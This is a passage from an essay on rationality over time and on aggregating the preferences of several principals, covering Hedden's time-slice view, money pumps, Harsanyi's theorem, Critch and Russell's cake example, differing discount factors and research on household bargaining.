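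One objection concerns Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. He seems irrational, yet physicists at a conference can hold the same range of opinions and all be rational. Hedden answers that the physicists have different evidence. He thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion, so for most of the day Frank holds opinions that his evidence doesn't support, and we can criticise him for that without comparing his opinions at different times. On his view, physicists with identical evidence would also have to agree in order to be rational.

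Part of Hedden's argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we need to know only a copy's evidence to work out what she should believe. Hedden concludes that rationality should not depend on who is the same person as whom.

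Hedden also denies that a predictable loss over time shows irrationality, and he supports this by comparing a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Christensen had argued similarly about himself and his wife. Hedden thinks the "ought" of rationality applies to the decisions a person makes at a particular moment, not to whole series of actions. If morality worked this way too, the principle that takes us from permitted choices to a permitted series would have nothing to apply to.

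The theory suits the steward well, because the steward's aims change from day to day with the client, just as the physicists' opinions differ because their evidence does. The theory is harder to apply to someone whose own tastes change for no reason. Hedden can criticise Frank because the evidence supports only one answer, but few people think that reason supports only one ranking of holidays.

*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (Doody 2019) describes two game shows. In the first, you put a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday, then change your mind and take the box with a skiing holiday. In the second, you put the voucher in the box that probably contains the holiday you want, but that holiday turns out to be in the other box, so you take that one. You miss out on $50 in both cases, but only the change of mind looks foolish.

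Doody thinks this is because people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves. If you had taken the beach holiday, nobody would have known you had changed your mind, whereas in the other game you could not have hidden your bad luck. We therefore have a reason to care now about how our choices fit together, even if no rule of rationality applies across time.

That reason should not guide a steward. A steward who keeps a bad investment to hide the mistake of buying it is protecting their own reputation at the client's expense. Stewards owe clients an honest account of the whole week, even if it is unflattering.

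Other critics argue that some rules of rationality apply across time. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) defends rules that govern processes, and thinks Hedden's arguments don't refute them. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes a rule requiring people to fill in the details of plans they have made only in outline. If Ann, Bea and Cal told the steward on Sunday to keep A all week, the steward would need to do something like this when each offer arrived.

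But the steward's duty does not depend on whether Hedden's theory is correct. The theory is about rationality, so even if it is correct and cyclic preferences are no fault in Mr S, a steward can still breach a duty by wasting the clients' money. Ann, Bea and Cal appointed a person for the whole week, and that person's promise to them lasted just as long. On Wednesday, the steward could not disclaim responsibility for Monday's $25 on the grounds that a different time slice had paid it.

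### When one of the parties may never exist

Sometimes a choice determines whether one of the people it concerns will exist at all. Many people think that if Alice will exist anyway, it is good to make her happier, but that creating her is neutral, so we have no reason to do it just because she would be happy. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* argues that someone who thinks this way can lose money.

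Suppose a person starts in a world where Alice will never exist. They accept a cent to ensure that she will exist and be slightly happy, since creating her is neutral and the cent is a gain. They then pay a dollar to make her very happy. Finally, they accept another cent to return to the world without her, which leaves them where they started but 98 cents poorer.

The same problem arises on a more moderate view, on which creating happy people has some value, but only a tenth as much as their happiness would otherwise have. If a very happy life is worth 2 units, creating it is worth only 0.2. Someone with this view would move to the world with a slightly happy Alice for free, pay 1 unit to make her very happy, and then accept 0.5 units to return to the world without her, ending up half a unit poorer.

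A person with foresight can avoid these losses by refusing to pay the dollar, just as Mr S avoided the standard money pump. The post sets this reply aside and considers only people who take each trade as it comes. But the order of offers that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz devised also works on people who look ahead. Suppose all the offers come before Alice could be born and stop as soon as the person accepts one.

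| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse, they expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 50 cents to rule Alice out | No Alice, 50 cents poorer | Alice very happy, 99 cents poorer |
| 2. Pay 99 cents for a very happy Alice | Alice very happy, 99 cents poorer | Alice slightly happy, 1 cent richer |
| 3. Take 1 cent for a slightly happy Alice | Alice slightly happy, 1 cent richer | No Alice, no change |

They would accept the third offer for the cent. So at the second offer, they expect Alice to exist whatever they do, and they pay 99 cents to improve her life. At the first offer, they are therefore choosing between paying 50 cents for a world without Alice and paying 99 cents for a world with her. Her existence is neutral, so they pay the 50 cents, although they could have had a world without Alice for nothing by refusing all three offers.

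Commenters on the post point out that people who hold philosophers' versions of this view don't have to make all three of the post's original trades. If only people who already exist matter, or only those who will exist whatever we do, there is no reason to pay the dollar. If only those who will actually exist matter, a person may turn down the last trade, because Alice will then exist and her happiness will count. And if we should avoid giving anyone a worse life than they could have had, it is wrong to create a slightly happy Alice when she could have been very happy.

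These answers also have problems. If only people who already exist matter, a dollar spent on Alice's happiness is wasted before she is born and worthwhile afterwards. One commenter imagines someone who knows that Alice's mother is in labour and calls the hospital to ask whether Alice has been born yet, in order to decide whether to spend the dollar.

The last answer makes choices depend on which options are available, and another commenter defends this with the case of someone considering having a child. Having a child and being a mediocre parent would be better for this person than having no child, and the child would have a decent life. Being a good parent would be better still, all things considered, because the child would gain so much. But it would be so much work that the person would rather have no child. If all three options are open, the person can decide not to have a child, because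 mediocre parenting is not acceptable when good parenting is possible, and staying childless leaves no child with a complaint.

This person's reason for not choosing the mediocre option is that the child could have had a better life. Someone who pays 50 cents to keep Alice from existing cannot give a reason like that. The hospital manager could point to a dying patient, and the steward to three clients who wanted different things, but here the only person who gains or loses is the one who paid.

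## What if the parties differ in beliefs, patience or bargaining power?

An agent who adds up what its principals stand to gain avoids cycles and most of the other problems described so far. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that an agent who respects its principals' unanimous judgements has to add up their gains, with a fixed weight for each principal. His theorem assumes that the principals agree about probabilities, but people who appoint an agent often disagree about what will happen. The weights start to change when the principals disagree in this way, differ in how long they are willing to wait, or gain or lose power over each other.

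### Harsanyi's theorem

People maximise expected utility if they value a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, counting each result in proportion to its probability. Suppose that all the parties and their agent do this, that they all use the same probabilities, and that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever every party is. The agent must then value every option p by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant:

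V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p)

Peitler and Schlag note that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led others to publish new ones. Dora and Evan illustrate the idea. Each gave 10 points to their favourite house, 0 to their least favourite and 4 to the lake. Suppose that each also gives 0 to staying at home, and that their agent values staying at home at 0, the sea at a and the mountains at b. A lottery with a 40% chance of the sea, a 40% chance of the mountains and a 20% chance of staying at home is worth 4 points to Dora and 4 to Evan. Both are indifferent between this lottery and the lake, so the agent must be too. The agent must therefore value the lake at 0.4a + 0.4b, the same as the lottery, which equals Dora's 4 points times a/10 plus Evan's 4 points times b/10. The same reasoning gives the value of any other house, with the same weights.

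Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that this version of the theorem allows negative weights, so an agent could count a sociopath's pleasure as a reason against an option. No weight can be negative if the agent must also prefer one option to another whenever some party does and none objects. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that small violations of unanimity still leave the agent with something close to a weighted sum.

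The theorem does not determine the weights. If Dora doubled all her scores and the agent halved her weight, the agent's choices would stay the same, so somebody still has to decide how her points compare with Evan's. One can also doubt that a fair agent should maximise expected utility. Suppose only one of them can have a prize that they value equally. An agent with equal weights is indifferent between tossing a coin for it and handing it to Dora. Anyone who thinks the toss is better because it gives Evan a chance has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions about the agent.

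### A cake of unknown colour

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) dropped the assumption that the parties share their probabilities. They had in mind agents that several states might own together, such as companies, robots and AI systems, but their main example is about two people and a cake. Suppose the two people are Dora and Evan. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Dora thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green. Evan's probabilities are the reverse. They know each other's opinions and still disagree, and they must instruct their agent before the cake arrives.

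If they tell the agent to split the cake, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Dora if the cake is red and to Evan if it is green. Dora and Evan would then each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this instruction.

No agent with fixed weights can do as well for both of them. With equal weights, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the agent splits it whatever its colour. Dora always gets the whole cake if her weight is more than 2/3, and Evan always gets it if her weight is less than 1/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the agent could use the colour to break the tie, but either Dora or Evan would still expect no more than 20.

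Critch and Russell prove that the agent must instead multiply each party's starting weight by the probability the party gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose the weights start out equal and the cake is red.

| | Dora | Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to a red cake | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New weight, scaled so that the two add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

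Giving the whole cake to Dora now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Evan scores 3. If Dora predicted a second, independent observation as well as she predicted the first, the weights would become about 0.99 for her and 0.01 for Evan. If Evan instead predicted the second as well as Dora predicted the first, the weights would be equal again.

The rule follows from looking at the whole plan in advance. Suppose a plan cannot be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, each judging by their own probabilities. If the agent may also draw lots between plans, any such plan maximises a weighted sum of what Dora expects and what Evan expects. Each expectation is itself a sum over the colours the cake might be. With equal starting weights, the part of the total that concerns a red cake is:

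0.5 × 0.9 × (Dora's utility) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (Evan's utility)

When the agent sees a red cake, it should maximize this part, so the probabilities have become part of the weights. If Dora and Evan had given red the same probability, that probability would multiply both terms without affecting the choice, and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Incoherence, or a bet kept?

The agent has ranked whole plans by a single total from the start, and that ranking is complete and transitive. Someone who saw only the deliveries would still find the agent erratic, because with the same two people and the same three ways to divide a cake, it gives everything to Dora one day and to Evan another, and the only difference is a colour that neither cares about. An agent that returned to equal weights on seeing the cake would be going back on its plan. It would split the cake, and both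 parties would have given something up beforehand to prevent that.

I would therefore call the shift a bet kept rather than a lapse in coherence.

Christensen and his wife lost money because a bookie profited from the difference between their forecasts. Dora and Evan are betting with each other, so no outsider takes a profit. Evan gets nothing if the cake is red, but he accepted the same terms as Dora and would have had the whole cake if it had been green. Critch and Russell add that a contract like this works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after its bets are settled.

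The agreement is still odd, because no single probability makes it a good deal for both. Dora gains only if the chance of a red cake is more than 2/3, and Evan gains only if it is less than 1/3. Whatever the colour, their utilities will add up to 30, whereas splitting the cake would have made the total 40. Economists call this kind of agreement, in which people's different beliefs offset their different desires, spurious unanimity.

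Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious unanimity can arise even between people with the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. Two politicians are considering a reform. The reform is worth 30 to the first and −70 to the second if a certain event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. Keeping the present policy is worth 0 to each. Both think the probability of the event is somewhere between 20% and 80%, and neither will call one policy at least as good as another unless that is true for every probability in the range.

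If the probability is 80%, the reform is worth 10 to the first politician, and if it is 20%, the reform is worth 10 to the second. So neither will say that the present policy is at least as good as the reform. But the reform leaves the two politicians worse off by a total of 40 whether or not the event happens, so a society that weighted them equally would have to say that the present policy is better. Society would then be making a judgement that every member withholds.

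Kurata and Nakamura prove that the conflict is general. If people's tastes are varied enough, a society that withholds judgement whenever all its members do can give weight only to people who share one exact probability, or to a single person. They propose that society defer to such agreement only when the members do not disagree about the outcomes themselves.

Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians if the event happens and −70 to both if it doesn't. They should want it only if the event's probability is at least 70%. One thinks the probability is between 60% and 80%, and the other thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the present policy. A society that considered only a probability of 80% would favour the reform even though neither politician can say this. Under the weaker principle, whichever probability we pick from each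 member's range, society must consider at least one weighted average of those probabilities.

An agent who deferred only to this kind of agreement could refuse to carry out Dora and Evan's bet, because they disagree about who should get the cake. Refusing seems too strict when two adults are staking their own dessert. It seems right for an official dividing medicine between two towns, if each town's mayor is sure that an epidemic will strike only there. The mayors might agree to send the whole supply to whichever town has the first case, but the official is responsible for the people who would then have none.

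The agent may also know more than its principals. Pitis observes that agreements based on differing beliefs serve the parties badly when the agent is better informed, and suggests trying to bring the parties' probabilities together. If the agent knows that the baker tosses a coin to choose the colour, the bet is worth only 15 to each party, less than half a cake is worth. The agent should tell them this before taking their instructions.

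### One patient party and one impatient one

People also differ in how much they mind waiting. A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies a benefit's value for each period of delay. Suppose Dora's is 0.9 and Evan's is 0.5, and their agent averages the two values. The agent can secure a shared benefit of 10 units now or 13.8 units one period later.

| Benefit | Value to Dora | Value to Evan | Average |
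|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.8 after one period | 12.42 | 6.9 | 9.66 |
| 10 after one period | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 13.8 after two periods | 11.18 | 3.45 | 7.31 |

The agent takes the 10 units now, but if both benefits are delayed by one period, it prefers to wait for the 13.8. Dora would wait in both cases and Evan in neither, so the reversal comes only from averaging. Evan cares so little about distant benefits that Dora's preference has more influence on the choice between them. The average value of a benefit falls by 30% over the first period of delay but by only about 24% over the second, and the fall per period approaches Dora's 10% as the delay grows.

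Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that no other way of combining the parties' utilities avoids the problem. They consider people with different discount factors who share a stream of benefits over several periods. They require the collective utility function to be smooth, to respect unanimity and to be time consistent, which for them mainly means that its rankings stay the same when all benefits are delayed by the same amount. If no two people have the same discount factor, the only functions that meet these requirements follow one person's preferences alone.

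The agent could instead average the discount factors rather than the values, and use 0.7 for every period. Its rankings then stay the same when everything is put off, but it no longer respects unanimity. For example, it rejects a plan that adds 4.8 units now, subtracts 14 after one period and adds 10 after two, even though every party favours the plan.

- Dora: 4.8 − 0.9 × 14 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.3
- Evan: 4.8 − 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 0.3
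- The agent: 4.8 − 0.7 × 14 + 0.49 × 10 = −0.1

Dora and Evan both want the plan, but an agent with a discount factor between theirs rejects it. Evan likes the early gain and Dora likes the late one, while for the agent the loss in the middle outweighs the two gains combined. Jackson and Yariv's proof uses the same kind of plan.

Voting does not help either. Suppose three people have discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1. They can keep a steady stream of benefits, change it by +1, −6 and +6 units over three periods, or change it by +2, −6 and +3. The least patient person cares only about the present, so they prefer the second change, then the first, then no change. The middle person prefers no change, then the second change, then the first. The most patient person prefers the first change, then no change, then the second. Majorities therefore prefer the first change to no change, the second change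 to the first, and no change to the second, which is a cycle like the one for Ann, Bea and Cal.

Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others. Tokens of different colours stood for different periods, and the experimenters gave recipients different discount factors by varying what each colour was worth to them. About three-quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Roughly a third acted as if they added up the recipients' payoffs, while the rest also cared about inequality. So people who choose for others tend to produce the reversals we would expect from the theorem, although this is no evidence that they ought to.

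### Keeping to a plan when the weights fade

The reversal does harm when the agent starts afresh each day. In an example from Pitis with the same two discount factors, an agent must choose between work and play every day. A day's play is worth 0.5 on a scale with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day's work is worth 0.3 on a scale with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the values on the two scales.

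| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan of the four. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because today's choice has no effect on later ones. Playing today is worth 0.5 and working today only 0.3, whatever happens afterwards. Seen from today, though, working tomorrow is worth 0.27 and playing tomorrow only 0.25, so the agent would give something up today to make itself work tomorrow.

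Pitis shows that the agent can keep to its plan if it multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor after each period. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9, so the agent compares 0.25 with 0.27 and works. The same rule applies to Dora and Evan. If their weights start equal, the ratio after one period is 9 to 5. The agent then values 13.8 units one period later at about 10.4, so it waits as planned. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also finds that time-consistent collective choice is possible when the weights change over time by a specific rule.

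This does not contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because they used "time consistent" in a stronger sense. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, in a narrower sense, from time invariance. Time consistency in this sense requires that a plan that is best at one date remain best at all later dates. Time invariance requires that preferences stay the same when the date of choice and the dates of all outcomes shift by the same amount. One person with a constant discount factor has both properties. An agent for Dora and Evan can be time consistent in the narrower sense without being time invariant, if it remembers when they appointed it.

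The drawback is that the more patient party gradually comes to dominate the agent's choices. After ten periods, Dora's weight is about 357 times Evan's. Evan can hardly call this unfair if he accepted the whole plan at the start, because he got more of what he wanted in the early periods, which were the ones he cared about. He may regret the plan when the tenth period arrives, but the agent can remind him of what he received in exchange.

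This answer fails if the people in the tenth period are not the ones who made the plan. Pitis notes that full consistency lets the first period's preferences decide everything that follows, and objects that a generation should not be bound by its ancestors' preferences. In one of his compromises, the agent lets the old weights fade by mixing the weights it has carried forward with fresh starting weights in each period. If it gives the old weights a large enough share, it still plays once and then works in the example, but the first planners' influence eventually becomes negligible. Such a rule might suit a trustee for a family over several generations, even though the trustee's plans would change a little with each generation.

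### Couples and their spending

Economists long treated a household as if it were one person with one set of preferences. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this on surveys of household spending in Canada. Suppose bus fares rise by a cent and a household, given just enough extra income to stay as well off as before, buys more petrol. If its purchases all come from one stable ranking, a one-cent rise in the price of a litre of petrol, compensated in the same way, must lead it to take as many extra bus rides as it bought extra litres of petrol. The same must hold for every pair of goods. Couples' spending failed this test, although that of people who lived alone passed.

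Browning and Chiappori then assumed only that couples reach efficient outcomes, meaning that neither partner could do better without the other doing worse. Such a couple acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, but the weights may depend on prices and incomes. A rise in bus fares can therefore affect petrol purchases in a second way, by changing how much say each partner has. With two people, only one number can shift, the weight of one partner relative to the other, so this second effect must equal the effect of fares on that weight times the effect of that weight on petrol purchases. The couple's spending may therefore depart from symmetry only in a simple pattern, and the Canadian data were consistent with it.

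*It's complicated* (Hubner 2026) used Dutch, Russian and Spanish data to test whether single people and people in couples have the same range of preferences, and rejected that hypothesis. We should therefore be careful about using single people's spending to infer what each partner in a couple wants. But this difference does not explain the failed test, because a couple with any single stable ranking should have passed it, however unusual their tastes.

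The efficiency assumption is more open to doubt. *Intra-Household Management of Joint Resources* (2021) cites Christopher Udry's finding that farming households in Burkina Faso did not allocate their resources efficiently. Changes in the weights cannot explain this, because an agent with any positive weights would have made the available improvements.

Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, compare three accounts of what makes spouses' weights change. Under full commitment, spouses settle their weights when they marry and never change them. Under no commitment, they renegotiate them every period. Under limited commitment, they keep their weights until one of them would be better off leaving, and then that person's weight rises just enough to make staying as good as leaving.

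These possibilities have different effects on how much people work. If a pay rise gives someone more say, they can use it to take more leisure, apart from any other effects of the higher wage. Under full commitment, a change in wages should not affect anyone's say. Under no commitment, only current wages should matter, while under limited commitment past wages should matter too, because the weights carry over from one period to the next. Using data from 15 European countries for 2005 to 2019, Chiappori and colleagues reject both full and no commitment in all but four countries. They do not reject limited commitment in any country, except possibly Greece, and they find that past pay rises generally increase the recipient's weight.

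### Should an agent follow the balance of power?

If the weights on the partners' utilities change with their bargaining power, a household can waste money in a way that neither partner wants. Suppose Dora and Evan have booked the house in the mountains, and they bargain afresh whenever their pay changes. In March, Dora gets a pay rise, which gives her more say, and they pay $25 to switch to the sea. In May, Evan gets a pay rise, and they pay another $25 to switch back. Each switch maximises a weighted sum of their utilities at the time, but the two switches cost them $50 and leave them with their original booking.

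The earlier shifts in weight are different because Dora and Evan could accept the rule behind them in advance. An agent who settles their bet about the cake, or lets Evan's weight fade as the periods pass, is carrying out the plan that scored best at the start, and that plan never includes a payment they both foresee will be wasted. Renegotiating in March and again in May doesn't follow such a plan. Limited commitment reduces the waste, because a pay rise changes nothing until somebody has a reason to leave.

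None of this gives a mediator appointed by Dora and Evan a reason to give Dora's interests more weight because she earns more. The household studies describe how couples behave, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If Dora would otherwise leave and both would be worse off, the mediator does have a reason to give her more, but only as much as it takes to keep her.

Even that concession can be unfair, depending on why one of them finds it easier to leave. Chiappori and colleagues point out that couples need some commitment if they are to invest in children or let one partner specialise in work at home. Suppose Evan gave up his job to look after the children, on the understanding that he and Dora would have an equal say. He now earns nothing and could not easily live alone, so if they bargained again he would have to accept less. A mediator who followed the balance of power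 would leave him worse off because of a decision they made together.
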